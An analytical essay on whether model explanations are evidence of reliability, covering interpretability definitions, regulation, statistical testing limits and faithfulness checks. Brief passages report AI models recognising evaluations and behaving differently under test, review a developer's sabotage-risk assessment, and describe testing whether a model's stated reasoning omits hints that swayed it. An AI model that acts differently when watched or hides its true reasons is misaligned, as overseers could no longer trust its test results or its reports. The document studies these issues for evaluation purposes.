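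The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. They say it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their doubts also fit an earlier METR review. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment assessment was, given that the model could recognise tests.

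A model that couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so reviewers can reach METR's conclusion without knowing what the model computes. They still need to know what it can do, which they judge from tests and from Anthropic's claim that its models have no strong hidden capabilities. The conclusion won't apply to a much more capable model. To judge that model safe, reviewers would need good evidence about its aims or the developer's safeguards, and in October 2026 METR did not think Anthropic had supplied enough of either.

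## Why there are no agreed definitions, and whether the argument needs them

Rudin and Amodei both use the word interpretability, but Rudin wants models that fit on an index card and Amodei wants something like a brain scan. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the word for anything that presents a model in terms a person can understand, which could include a heat map laid over an X-ray. Leblanc uses it only for what someone can understand by looking at the model itself, so a heat map would not count. He cites a dozen other attempts at a definition and adds that interpretability is subjective, because two people can disagree about whether they understand the same model.

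This is awkward for anyone who wants to treat interpretability as evidence of reliability, since it isn't clear what the evidence is.

### Lipton's taxonomy

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from it. He divides transparency into three kinds, depending on whether a person can understand the whole model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

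The first is a decision tree, which sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions. Each applicant answers ten questions, but every answer leads to a different next question, so the complete tree contains 1,023 of them. The second is a small neural network with two inputs, the number of late payments and the percentage of available credit in use. It calculates three intermediate numbers, replaces any negative ones with zero, and combines them into a score:

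*a = 0.9 × late payments − 0.02 × credit in use − 0.3*

*b = −0.5 × late payments + 0.04 × credit in use + 0.1*

*c = 0.2 × late payments + 0.01 × credit in use − 1*

*score = a + 0.6b + 0.9c − 1.9*

For an applicant with two late payments who uses 35% of her credit, *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is −0.25, which becomes zero. Her score is −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% chance of default.

The network passes Lipton's strictest test, because anyone with a calculator can work through all of it in a minute or two. The tree fails if the person has to keep all 1,023 questions in mind, but passes if she only has to follow one applicant through ten of them. Lipton notices this difference and suggests that the test may be two tests, one for the size of the model and one for the computation needed for a single prediction.

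The tree does better when the test is whether each part makes sense. A question such as "more than two late payments?" has an obvious meaning. In the network, *a* falls and *b* rises as the applicant uses more credit, and neither number corresponds to anything a loan officer would recognise.

Understanding a training algorithm means knowing what it will do with new data. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton says nobody can guarantee this for modern neural networks. He doesn't say where decision trees fall, but they probably belong in between. The usual algorithm repeatedly picks the question that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. People can follow each step, but the steps may not lead to the best possible tree.

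Post hoc explanation can reverse the order again. A feature attribution based on small changes to the inputs shows that, for the same applicant, the network's score rises by 0.6 per late payment and by 0.004 per percentage point of credit in use, so late payments are the bigger problem. The method reveals nothing about the tree, because the tree's output stays the same until an input crosses a threshold. Lipton warns that such explanations are only local. For example, a third late payment would add 0.6 to this applicant's score, but a fourth would add about 1.0.

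Whether the tree is more interpretable than the network therefore depends on what the speaker means by "interpretable". Lipton asks researchers to choose a definition before they call a model interpretable. They can demonstrate transparency directly, but if they offer a post hoc explanation, they should state its purpose and provide evidence that it works. He also points out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency and can only explain themselves afterwards, so a bank that demanded full transparency from its model would be holding it to a stricter standard than its loan officers.

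### Krishnan's argument against the concept

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that the concept of interpretability is worth refining. She argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a short list of rules, captures it.

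Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, explains that defining an interpretable model as an "understandable" one just replaces one unclear word with another. The definition also leaves open whether people need to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Krishnan thinks the last two are easy to confuse. A trace of the activity that led a network to refuse a loan gives the cause of the refusal but may not justify it. She compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

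Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. For example, a bank that finds its model approves equally creditworthy men and women at different rates can retrain the model without knowing how it works. She complains that talk of a "black box problem" describes one possible solution as if it were the problem, which discourages people from looking for other solutions.

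This is good advice for people who can say exactly what they want, but the case for explanation rests on tasks where they can't. The researchers in the pneumonia project wanted to keep patients safe, but they had no reason to check asthmatic patients separately until they read the rule. Krishnan allows for such cases. She recommends restating the discussion in terms of its goals only "where possible", and says she has made no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

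Her distinction between causes and justifications is sound, but it matters more for defending a decision than for finding a fault. The metal token in the X-rays was a cause of the network's predictions but could not have justified any of them. A doctor who learned about it would therefore have had good reason to distrust the network.

### Why a check can work without a single definition

Doctors know that a blood count can detect anaemia, even though they have no definition of "examination" that captures what a blood count and an X-ray have in common. They need to know how often each test is right about a particular condition.

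People who use explanations to judge models can give the same reply. Without settling what interpretability is, researchers can estimate how often reliable and unreliable models each produce plausible explanations if they fix a procedure, including what the reader sees, how long she has and what counts as approval.

There may be good reasons to have several procedures. Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that different stakeholders require different explanations. A refused applicant might want to know what to change before she applies again. An auditor is more likely to care about patterns across thousands of applicants, and an engineer about which part of the system to repair. A definition broad enough to cover all these needs would give little guidance to any of them.

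The reply has a drawback, because evidence about one kind of explanation does not automatically apply to another. The asthma rule is a reason to read rule lists, but hardly a reason to trust a chatbot's chain of thought. Anyone who claims that interpretable models are safer still has to say which kind of interpretability they mean. So the argument for explanation needs Lipton's precision, but it does not need the general definition that Krishnan finds missing.

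### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought in 2017 that researchers were mostly relying on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

The most direct way to evaluate explanations is an experiment with real users doing the real task. Researchers might give doctors a model's explanations and count how many more errors the doctors find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with explanations that people write to help one another do the same task. Such experiments take a lot of experts' time, but they measure what the explanations are supposed to achieve.

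A cheaper option is to give ordinary people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Choosing the better explanation mainly measures plausibility. Predicting the output measures whether people understand the model, but not whether they would notice a mistake. Someone could correctly predict that the pneumonia model would rate asthmatic patients as low-risk without questioning whether that rating is right.

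At the third level, researchers score an explanation without involving people, using a formula that often measures sparsity, such as the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula is a good guide. Without such experiments, researchers are using sparsity as a proxy for understanding, which they hope to use in turn as a proxy for reliability.

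The second proxy can easily go wrong. Suppose one loan model uses three inputs, including an "affluence index" calculated from 200 kinds of purchase, and another uses six items from the application form. The first is sparser, but most people would find the second easier to understand. An algorithm that minimised the number of inputs would choose the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how anyone could compare models that are sparse in different units, such as one that uses few inputs and one that compares each case to a few typical examples.

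Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using data to find out which features of an explanation matter, instead of defining them in advance. Researchers would fill in a large table with real tasks as its rows and explanation methods as its columns. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four questions deep helped American doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical methods could then find groups of tasks that need similar explanations. They guess that it matters whether the user wants to understand one decision or a general pattern, how much time she has, and how expert she is. They admit that filling in the table would take a lot of work, since every entry requires its own experiment.

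Nine years later, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) still describes a field without agreed standards. The paper proposes judging research by whether it leads people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. Its criteria are how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

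Orgad and colleagues also ask for comparisons with simpler methods. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which changing a language model's instructions or training it further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Someone who uses an explanation as a proxy for reliability acts on it by approving or rejecting a model. The obvious experiment would compare how many faulty models people approve with and without the explanation. If the people and models were real, it would belong to the first of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels.

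### Definitions from standards bodies

Standards bodies have chosen different definitions. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its 2022 vocabulary for AI, defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. A feature attribution that lists late payments and credit in use seems to meet the ISO definition, but it fits NIST's less well because it leaves out the mechanism.

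Both bodies use "transparency" to mean making information about a system available. A bank could do this by publishing its data sources and test results, even if nobody understood how its network worked.

ISO and NIST define reliability in more similar terms, and neither definition mentions explanation. The ISO vocabulary defines it as consistent intended behaviour and results. NIST uses another ISO definition, the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Under these definitions, a system can be reliable without being explainable, and whether an explanation is evidence of reliability is a factual question.

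### What the EU AI Act requires

A law has to be more definite than a research programme, because companies need to know what would break it. The European Union's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess borrowers or job applicants and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Provision | What it requires | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
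| Article 11, technical documentation | Records that demonstrate compliance | Documentation |
| Article 13, transparency | Instructions for use, and enough transparency for users to interpret the output | Documentation |
| Article 14, human oversight | People who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it | Human understanding and control |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life | Measured performance |
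| Article 86, right to explanation | A clear account of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Reasons |

The Act does not let a company substitute an explanation for accuracy, or the reverse. Article 14 comes closest to treating transparency as a safeguard, since it relies on the people overseeing a system to notice when something is wrong. Article 86 gives the person affected an account of the decision, which may not describe the model's calculation. A refused borrower might learn that the bank relied heavily on a credit score and that her late payments counted against her, but not how the model produced the score.

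"Transparency" has yet another meaning in Article 50, which requires companies, for example, to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. People can be told this without learning how the chatbot works.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the requirements for uses such as lending and hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 11, 13, 14 and 15. Obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

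Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether a refused borrower can use the right before December 2027.

The amendments change the timetable more than the content of the requirements. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, but it lets smaller companies use a simplified form. It does not define how transparent a system must be to count as "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13.

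Technical standards could help to settle this, but most of them are late. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write them, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, lists the delay among the problems that made compliance more burdensome than expected. A lender preparing for 2027 therefore cannot yet look up how transparent its model has to be. No figure is set for "appropriate" accuracy either, but the lender at least knows how to measure accuracy.

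### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Another approach is to set standards for the claims people base on an explanation. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three requirements for claims about how a model works. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism each time they look, including when they vary the inputs. It is predictive if it correctly forecasts what the model will do in new conditions.

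They give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for the doctor, and the model chooses the masculine form. Researchers suspect the model assumes doctors are men, and they find a neuron that produces the masculine form when active. In the imaginary training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could therefore be detecting either doctors or men, and only the first would mean the model is biased.

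The two accounts predict different activity in the neuron for a sentence about a female doctor, so testing such a sentence could distinguish between them. More sentences like those in the training data can't do this, however consistently the neuron responds to them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim must be predictive, as well as falsifiable and reproducible, before anyone acts on it.

They then judge four families of methods by these standards and find that none meets all three:

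| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and base the output on them | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, the weights a model gives to different words | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a concept in internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

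These verdicts come from reading the literature, and Lee and colleagues give no scoring procedure that another team could repeat. Some of the evidence is specific, though. Researchers used chat-formatted text to find a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text. An auditor who relied on that feature might have judged the chatbot correctly but misjudged the same model in another product.

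Prediction is the most useful of the three requirements for judging reliability, which includes behaviour under distribution shift. If an explanation of the translation model leads researchers to expect errors about female doctors, they know which sentences to test. They still have to run those tests, because by this standard an explanation becomes credible through testing and can't replace it altogether.

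### Scores for stability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, propose something easier to calculate. Their Explanation Reliability Index measures how much an explanation changes when something minor changes, such as a little noise in the inputs, a duplicate input or another round of training. By "reliability" they mean the stability of the explanation, not the reliability of the model. If Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the new ones, then

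*index = 1 / (1 + Δ)*

Suppose a feature attribution gives −0.30 for late payments, −0.12 for credit in use and +0.05 for the age of the oldest account. After a tiny change to the inputs, the scores become −0.26, −0.15 and +0.05. The straight-line distance between the two sets is 0.05, so the index is 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 0.95. If the bank wrote the same scores as percentages, the distance would be 5 and the index would fall to about 0.17. The index is therefore meaningful only if researchers first put all explanations on the same scale.

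If a weather model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, an attribution method may split the credit for a prediction arbitrarily between the two inputs, making temperature look less important than it is. Sengupta and colleagues report that several popular attribution methods are unstable when inputs overlap in this way.

One method in their results, MCIR, has no drift by construction, so its perfect score is not an experimental finding. Another has a reported drift of −0.29, although drift cannot be negative under their definition.

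An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be worthless. Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explanation, which gives the same scores whatever the input. It scored 1, the maximum, for stability over time, but a predictor built from its highest-ranked inputs did no better than guessing the average every time. A genuine attribution method scored only 0.21, yet the inputs it ranked highest explained 87% of the variation in the outcome. They conclude that stability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. The constant explanation shows that stability isn't sufficient, but the genuine method's success despite its low score makes it doubtful that stability is necessary.

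A faithful explanation should sometimes change. Because of the Rashomon effect, a bank that retrains its model may get one that is just as accurate but relies on different inputs. Accurate explanations of the two models would then differ, and the difference would lower the score on the index. But an explanation of the pneumonia network that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray would score a perfect 1, even though doctors would not learn about the metal token from it.

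## How much testing can show without an explanation

Engineers can estimate how often a car fails even if, as Doshi-Velez and Kim argue, they cannot list every scenario in which it might fail. If they drive it on ordinary roads for long enough and count the crashes, the test will include scenarios that nobody thought of. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of Waymo's driverless taxis. Over roughly 50 million miles, the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, so chance alone would probably move the rate by no more than a quarter either way. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers faced similar roads, but it does not require knowing how the software recognises a pedestrian.

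Counting becomes much less informative when failures are so rare that the testers have not seen any.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, and its chance of failing each one was *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, the record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that solves

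*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

Three thousand clean trials therefore support a claim that the model fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. If people used it a million times a day, the same record would be compatible with 1,000 failures a day. To support a claim of one failure in a billion, testers would need about three billion clean trials. A single failure during testing raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so testers would need nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

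Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need just under four million miles without one to show that its injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

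Driving the required distances no longer looks impossible. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Although it comes from the company, this is strong evidence about injuries. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because the 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. The human rate also covers motorcycles, lorries and every kind of American road, whereas Waymo's taxis work in a limited number of places.

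Waymo also collected most of this evidence after it had started carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many driverless cars were on the road. A track record can justify trust in a system, but people bear the risk while the record builds up.

### Reliability too high to test

Some systems need to be far more reliable than a car. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The size of aircraft fleets helps explain why the requirement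 is so strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error roughly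 once in 5,000 years of running.

The limit is on the number of trials, not on the time they take. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the aircraft standard would take only about 1.3 years. Many machine learning models are more like this system than like an autopilot, and a bank could run billions of invented loan applications through a scoring model. But the testers also have to know the right answers, and no bank has billions of past borrowers whose repayments it could check.

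Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should expect after seeing a clean record. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program runs for *t* hours without failing, then

*chance that it runs for another s hours without failing = t / (t + s)*

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing and only a 9% chance that it will run for another 10,000. A tester can reasonably be more confident than this only if she has other evidence, such as the developers' success with earlier products. But even if all eight earlier products of a development method met the required standard, a tester with no prior opinion about the method should give the next product only a 90% chance of meeting it. The same problem limits the reliability indicators in Durán's theory.

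Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a cautious way to combine test results with other evidence about a network. Assessors first state only what they can defend from the way the network was built and checked, for example that they are 90% confident it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. They then adopt the least favourable starting belief that fits this statement, and update it as trials without failures accumulate. An explanation or a bound obtained from the model's structure might contribute to the starting belief.

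Most models in the debate over explanation do not have to meet anything like the aircraft standard. A lender expects some borrowers to default, and a few thousand past loans are enough to measure the model's error rate well. For these models, whether the trials resemble actual use is a bigger concern than the number of trials.

### Trials that do not resemble use

Zhao and colleagues define a model's failure rate as a sum over all the inputs it could receive:

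*failure rate = sum of (1 if the model is wrong on the input, otherwise 0) × (chance of meeting that input in use)*

Engineers call the probabilities of the different inputs a system receives its operational profile. If the profile changes, the failure rate can change even though the model does not. Suppose an X-ray model is wrong about every image from a portable scanner and right about all the others. Testers at a hospital with no portable scanners record 3,000 trials without an error and calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At a second hospital, where a fifth of the images come from portable scanners, the model fails 20% of the time. The testers calculated their bound correctly, but it applied only to the first hospital.

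The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 X-rays of the same 300 patients would provide less evidence than 3,000 X-rays of different people. Zhao and colleagues add that the usual calculation assumes "a frozen system in an unchanging environment". Strictly, a company that updates its model has to start counting again. Zhao and colleagues also call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for every safety argument based on use in the field. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that although people talk about the reliability of an ordinary program, they can measure only its reliability in a particular environment.

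A language model can behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that November, reported more signs than before that the model recognised evaluations. More trials of the same kind would not correct for this.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two models from the same training process with the same score often behave differently in use. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses a shortcut can score the same as one that doesn't, and which one the developer gets depends on accidents of training. The pneumonia network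 was a slightly different case, because recognising the hospital improved the held-out score and so training favoured the shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

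A much larger network, already trained on 300 million images, did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. But copies of it still varied. On pictures with altered contrast, their scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in conditions more realistic than heavily pixelated pictures. They trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. The versions' performance varied significantly more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether two sentences had similar meanings. All the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task, but they differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations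 and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Simple models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted the pressure inside the eye from genetic data. The models did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. A drawback of the Rashomon effect is that a developer who can choose among many equally accurate models can end up with a bad one, even if the models are linear.

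A good record therefore applies to a particular trained model, not to the procedure used to train it. If a hospital's supplier retrains its eye-disease model on the same data, the hospital should test the new version on its own cameras, even if the supplier's test score has not changed.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific requirement that the held-out score does not cover. A lender could compare the model's error rates for different groups of applicants, try the model on applicants from a region missing from the training data, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the decision and see whether it does. The lender can run these tests without looking inside the model, but they only check requirements that someone has thought of, so they reduce incompleteness without removing it.

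An analyst could now use Heile and colleagues' method to run the same stress test on almost all the good, very small decision trees for a dataset. Retraining a large network 50 times gives only a sample of the models that training could have produced.

### Testing for consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much a better test can reveal from outputs alone. Its 544 questions form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows several coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

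Kelly and colleagues gave each model a lenient score, which allowed retries, as well as the strict score for consistency. The best five models all got 100% on the lenient score and averaged only 86% on the strict one, so they could do the tasks but did not do them every time. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a much wider spread than on a single try, so a buyer choosing among them would learn more from the strict test. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

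Kelly and colleagues also found roughly where the models were weak by sorting their wrong answers on the exam. Visual perception accounted for 73% of these, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text. People often want an explanation so that they can locate a fault, but Kelly and colleagues did this without one, although they still could not say why a model miscounted the mugs.

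The 86% does not estimate how often these models handle easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the mistake looked absurd. The exam is therefore harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, which makes it good for finding weaknesses but not for estimating a failure rate in ordinary use. It is also short for such an estimate. Even if a model passed all 136 families and they were a random sample of its future work, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.2%.

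### A fairness test with two groups

Part of fairness is easy to measure, though fairness as a whole seems harder to measure than safety. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan model treats two ethnic groups differently. For a trial period, it lends to everyone who applies, so that it can learn whether the people the model would have rejected repay. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 repay, and in group B, 500 do. The model recommends 800 applicants from group A, of whom 720 repay, and 400 from group B, of whom 360 repay.

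| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model recommended | 80% | 40% |
| Recommended applicants who repaid | 90% | 90% |
| Good borrowers the model rejected | 10% | 28% |
| Defaulters the model recommended | 40% | 8% |

The bank can calculate all of this from the recommendations and repayments, without knowing anything about how the model works. But it needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, which many lenders do not record.

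The bank would have learned much less from a list of the model's inputs. The list might contain late payments, credit in use and postcode, but not ethnicity. If the model subtracts ten points for certain postcodes, and 90% of group B and 10% of group A live there, group B loses nine points on average and group A loses one. A fuller explanation would show the ten-point deduction but not who lived in those postcodes. Leblanc notes that links like the one between postcode and ethnicity are unknown and may be numerous.

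But the table does not settle whether the model is fair. The bank could defend it by pointing out that 90% of the recommended applicants in each group repaid. A good borrower in group B could reply that the model was nearly three times as likely to reject her as a good borrower in group A. If the bank changed the model so that group B had the same two error rates as group A, it would recommend 450 of group B's good borrowers and 200 of its defaulters. Only 69% of the people recommended from that group would then repay.

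Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this conflict follows from arithmetic. If *r* is the share of a group that repays and *v* is the share of its recommended applicants who repay, then

*share of defaulters recommended = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × share of good borrowers recommended*

This is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%, for group A and 1 × 1/9 × 0.72, or 8%, for group B. If *v* is the same for both groups but *r* is not, at least one of the other two shares must differ. The only useful exception is a model that never recommends a defaulter.

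Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for models that give probabilities, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). People might want a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in both groups. They might also want borrowers who repay to have the same average score in both groups, and borrowers who default to have the same average score in both. A model can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

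COMPAS scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who were not arrested again, it rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

Anyone who tests a model for fairness therefore has to choose a criterion first. The bank could aim to reject good borrowers at equal rates in both groups, or to make a recommendation mean the same thing in both. It cannot learn which matters more by finding out that the model subtracts ten points for a postcode. Once the bank or a regulator has decided, a test can directly measure how well the model meets the criterion. Doshi-Velez and Kim are right that nobody has fully encoded fairness, but part of what is missing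 is a decision that people cannot get from an explanation of the model.

Direct measurement is also imprecise for small groups. D'Amour and colleagues compared versions of a skin-disease model across skin types, but had only 109 test images of one of the darker types, too few for a reliable comparison. Even if a model had made no mistakes on those images, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 2.7%. A bank comparing every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would have 1,024 groups, so 3,000 applicants would give it an average of about three people per group. A readable model applies the same rule to a group of three as to a group of 3,000, so a reader may notice a problem for a small group that the bank has too few applicants to detect by testing.

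## Whether explanations describe what the model does

The argument for explanation assumes that explanations are faithful, but researchers usually have no correct explanation of a neural network to check them against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Since a faithful explanation may not look sensible, they test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

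### Testing without the right answer

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications, and an attribution method gives late payments most of the weight. The bank could test the method by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers, which erases what the network learned, and running the method again. If late payments still get most of the weight, the method was not describing anything the network had learned.

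The bank could also test the explanation by removing inputs. It might replace an applicant's number of late payments, which the explanation marks as important, with the average for all applicants and see how far her score moves, then do the same with an input marked as unimportant. If the second change moves the score more, the explanation has probably ranked the two inputs wrongly.

Researchers can ask a language model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably one of the reasons, and the researchers can check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

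The effect of removing an input can be hard to interpret. Suppose a network rejects any applicant with either a past bankruptcy or more than three late payments. If an applicant has both, removing either one does not change the decision, although both count against her. Blanking out part of an image is also a problem, because the network may not have been trained on images with grey patches and may react to the patch itself.

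Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by retraining the network on images with the same pixels removed. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. However, a retrained network is a different network, so the result partly reflects which pixels carry information, not only which ones the original network used.

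### Sanity checks for heat maps

The best-known test with random parameters is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's output. The researchers randomised the parameters of trained image networks one layer at a time, starting at the output, until nothing the networks had learned was left. They made the maps again after each step.

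Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, passed the test, as did GradCAM without the "guided" step.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels were unrelated to what the digits looked like, the network did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

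Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any network, and the two looked strikingly similar. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird", regardless of how the network reached that answer.

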